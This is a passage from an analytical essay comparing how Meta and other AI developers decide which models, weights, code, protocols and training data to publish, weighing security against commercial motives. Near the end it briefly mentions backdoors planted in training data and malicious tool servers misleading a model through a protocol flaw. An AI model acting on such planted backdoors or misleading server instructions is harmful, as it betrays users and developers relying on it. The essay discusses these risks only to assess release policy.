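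Wang also has a stake in both sides of the decision, because he runs the group that builds the models and, as Chief AI Officer, oversees the tests and can approve a release. In August Zuckerberg promised a check on this. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release meets them. That would be a real improvement if the board can get technical advice from people who don't report to Wang. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open didn't mention a board review.

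Meta mostly does not guard things it has already revealed. It withheld Muse Spark's architecture in April, but the weights and accompanying code made it public in October. A possible exception is Muse Spark 1.3, which remains closed even though it shares a base model with Muse Spark Open, as PyTorch disclosed. A base model is the result of the first and usually most expensive stage of training, so a thief who took Muse Spark 1.3 would gain only the improvements from its later training. Meta may want to keep those from competitors, but doing so makes the public little safer unless that training added dangerous skills. Muse Wonder has its own, larger base model, so Meta still has something to protect there.

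The public can't judge how well Meta secured the weights before release. In its framework, Meta promises a baseline of protection against insiders and outsiders but doesn't commit to any of RAND's five security levels. Nothing suggests that Muse Spark Open leaked early. For three days in October, though, Meta was guarding both a model it meant to sell and one it was about to give away, which is when staff would be most tempted to handle the second model's weights carelessly.

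The last test, whether decisions follow risk or revenue, needs a comparison of individual decisions.

| Meta's decision | Security explanation | Commercial explanation | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Instagram's code secret | Attackers would search it for flaws | Competitors would study it, and few outsiders would improve it | Mainly commerce |
| Close Muse Spark in April 2026 | Its abilities were new, and Meta wanted to watch how people used it | Meta had a competitive model again and wanted to keep the advantage | Unsettled |
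| Publish Muse Glimmer | Similar models were already public | It attracts developers at little cost in sales | Both |
| Publish Muse Spark Open | Stronger coding models were public, and Meta had added safety training | Muse Wonder had replaced it as the product to sell | Unsettled |
| Charge large hosting companies | None | Cloud companies would otherwise resell the model for free | Commerce |
| Forbid military and infrastructure uses | It deters companies that obey licences | It protects Meta's reputation | Some of each |
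| Keep Muse Wonder closed | It is Meta's most capable model | Customers pay for it | Unsettled |

Glimmer is the easiest case to judge. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gave it 35 points on an index of general ability, against 57 for the closed Muse Spark 1.2. Kimi K2.5 and a small Qwen model, both already free to download, scored 36 and 38. Publishing Glimmer therefore added very little to what anyone could do, and Meta didn't have to sacrifice safety or sales.

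Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed is much harder to judge. In 2024 Zuckerberg said Meta might not publish a model if its abilities changed dangerously or if it became more of a product in itself. By October 2026 Muse Wonder had clearly become more of a product, since Meta was charging for it, and its abilities may have changed dangerously too. Either reason would be enough to keep the model closed, so we can infer very little from the decision about which one Meta cared about.

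The choice also fits poorly with Zuckerberg's own argument. He wrote in August that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI, and according to Kitson, he suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Meta can answer that Muse Wonder isn't hidden from the public, since anyone may pay to use it. But OpenAI and Google could say the same of their best models, and accepting that defense would greatly weaken the essay's case for open weights.

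Meta's decision once open models have matched Muse Wonder will be better evidence of why it withheld the weights. If Meta still sells access and refuses to release them, commerce is the better explanation. If it publishes them while customers are still paying, security probably had more to do with the delay. Meta could also train a better model to sell and then publish Muse Wonder, as it did with Muse Spark, in which case the reason for the delay would remain unclear.

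### How other developers divide their assets

Eight other developers make the same decisions in different ways. The years in the table are those in which the company published the asset.

| Developer | Best or largest models | Other weights | Product code | Tools and protocols | Data and training recipes | Reason given, or likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 series: secret | gpt-oss (2025) | ChatGPT: secret | Codex coding agent (2025) | Mostly secret | Given: open models must first pass misuse tests |
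| Anthropic | Claude: secret | None | Claude Code: secret until it leaked | Model Context Protocol (2024) | Mostly secret | Given: downloaded models lack guardrails |
| Google | Gemini: secret | Gemma series (from 2024) | Search: secret | Gemini CLI and Agent2Agent (2025) | Mostly secret | Likely: free models bring cloud customers |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max: published, with commercial limits | Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | Qoder: secret | Qwen Code (2025) | Mostly secret | Likely: cloud and software sales |
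| DeepSeek | V4-Pro: published | Small versions of R1 (2025) | App: secret | Fast routines for training and running models (2025) | Data secret, many methods in papers | Given: secrecy brings only a temporary lead |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3: published, with limits on large hosts | Kimi K2 (2025) | App: secret | Kimi CLI (2025) | Data secret, some methods in papers | Likely: wide use, and income from hosts |
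| Mistral | Large 4: published | Many, from Mistral 7B (2023) | Chat assistant: secret | Vibe coding agent (2025) | Mostly secret | Likely: customers who want control of their models |
| Amazon | Nova: secret | Ergo (2026) | Cloud and shop: secret | Strands Agents (2025) | Mostly secret | Given: training costs too much to give away |

All eight companies keep the code of their main products secret, and none publishes enough data and code for others to rebuild its best model. The American companies keep the weights of their best models secret and may publish those of others, while the three Chinese companies and Mistral publish the weights of very large models and try to earn money in other ways.

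OpenAI has changed its policy most often. It held back GPT-2 in 2019, citing spam and offensive text among its concerns, and published it nine months later. It kept GPT-3 closed in 2020, then published gpt-oss in 2025 after testing how dangerous attackers could make it. Those tests are the best evidence that danger affected any of the eight developers' decisions about weights. But publishing gpt-oss also cost OpenAI few sales, because it was weaker than the models OpenAI was selling.

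Anthropic's policy on weights is the simplest, because it publishes none. RedMonk accepts that the company is sincere about the danger of publishing them, but points out that it also has a commercial incentive not to. Anthropic has trouble with the fifth test, because it still keeps its 2023 models closed even though they are far weaker than models anyone can now download. It may worry that the weights would reveal techniques it still uses, but keeping them closed for that reason would protect its secrets rather than the public. The danger explains much better why it withholds the newest Claude models, especially where it couldn't rule out that they would help weapons programmes.

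Moonshot's licence became stricter as its models improved. K3 was better at building exploits than earlier open models, but the new clause in its licence restricts large hosting companies, not hackers. Moonshot may have tested K3 carefully in private, but the change outsiders can see protects its revenue.

At Amazon's 2025 conference, Matt Garman, who runs its cloud business, gave a frankly commercial reason for not releasing open weights: "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." On 1 December 2026, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which it promoted as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The release is consistent with Garman's remark if Ergo was cheap to train or brings customers to Amazon's cloud. Garman never claimed to be protecting the public, so he can't be accused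 of presenting a business policy as a security policy.

### Keeping the best model and publishing the rest

Meta, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all publish some weights while keeping their strongest models closed. The best argument for this policy is that it gives defenders a head start. Muse Spark, for example, was closed for 190 days before Meta published a version of it, so Meta had about six months to see how people misused it.

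A developer that keeps a model closed for six months to protect the public should be able to say what it or others did in that time to reduce the danger, because a long delay doesn't prove that anyone used the time well. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American ones often take a hundred days or more, if they publish at all. It thinks safety reviews caused most of the early delays and commercial motives cause most of the recent ones. But it doesn't show how it separated the two, and Z.ai spent its two weeks with GLM-5.3 on safety tests.

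The policy is weakest where it treats a model's size or age as evidence of safety. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta published in 2025 with 400 billion parameters, scored 14 on the Artificial Analysis index. Glimmer scored 35 16 months later with less than a tenth of the parameters. Some of that improvement came from distillation, since Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) notes that Meta distilled Glimmer from a larger Muse model. A developer that always publishes small models will therefore publish increasingly capable ones, so the safety of small models in 2025 is no evidence that a small model in 2027 will be safe.

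If a company always publishes its second-best model once a better one is for sale, and its models keep improving, it will eventually publish one that helps a novice make a weapon. Fixed thresholds such as Meta's can prevent this, but only if they can stop a release the company has already promised.

### Publishing weights without the data or the recipe

Most open-weight developers publish a finished model but keep secret the recipe for building the next one. Commercial interest explains this well, because a competitor with the recipe could catch up faster. Security is also a respectable reason, since a company might judge that today's model is harmless enough to publish but that its recipe would later help someone build a dangerous one.

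Privacy and copyright are also reasons to withhold training data. A company can't ask millions of people for permission to republish their writing, and a complete list of sources would help anyone preparing a copyright lawsuit. The copyright reason protects the company more than the public, which may be partly why it appeals to companies.

DeepSeek has described its methods in more detail than most developers. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that closed technology gives only a temporary advantage and that the company's real strength is its team. His view fits the earlier evidence that other developers soon rediscover techniques, and it also suits a company that needs to attract researchers and can't easily outspend American competitors.

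A developer that withholds its training data asks users to trust claims they can't check. If it says that it removed dangerous biology from the training text, outsiders can test the model but can't search the text. They also can't easily tell whether someone planted a backdoor or whether the developer trained on answers from Claude. A developer that withholds data for security reasons should offer another way to check its claims, such as letting an independent auditor examine the data in private, but few developers that publish weights do.

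A company can fairly say that keeping its training recipe secret slows down its competitors, and perhaps foreign governments, but it can't say that this makes the published model any safer.

### Publishing tools while guarding the weights

In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Before that, a developer who wanted several models to use a company's calendar might have had to write a separate connection for each. A protocol is useful only if other people adopt it, so keeping it secret would have defeated its purpose. Publishing it revealed nothing about Claude's weights, and engineers who build on it can find faults and propose corrections. A company that publishes its tools but keeps its weights secret may therefore be asking the same questions about both and reaching different answers.

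Competitors gain as well. MCP-Atlas, the test on which Muse Spark Open did so well, measures how models use tools on 36 live servers that follow Anthropic's protocol. Meta has in effect published a free model that is excellent at using a closed competitor's standard. Anthropic still profits if the standard makes Claude, the model it sells, more useful, but it evidently didn't design the protocol to work only with its own products.

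The distinction between tools and products is weak because companies draw it wherever it suits them. OpenAI publishes the code of its Codex coding agent, which runs on customers' computers, while Anthropic tried to keep the code of Claude Code secret. The two programs do much the same job and face similar attacks. Either publishing such code is seriously dangerous and OpenAI shouldn't do it, or it is safe and security gives Anthropic little reason for secrecy, particularly now that the code has leaked. Anthropic's program may contain better ideas that competitors would copy, which is a good commercial reason to hide it.

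Openness about tools also shouldn't earn a company much credit for openness about models. Codex's full source code shows how the program asks permission to run a command, but not why the model proposed that command. A published protocol can also spread a design flaw to every product that uses it. If the protocol makes it easy for a malicious server to mislead a model, those products remain vulnerable until the protocol's maintainers agree on a fix and thousands of developers install it.
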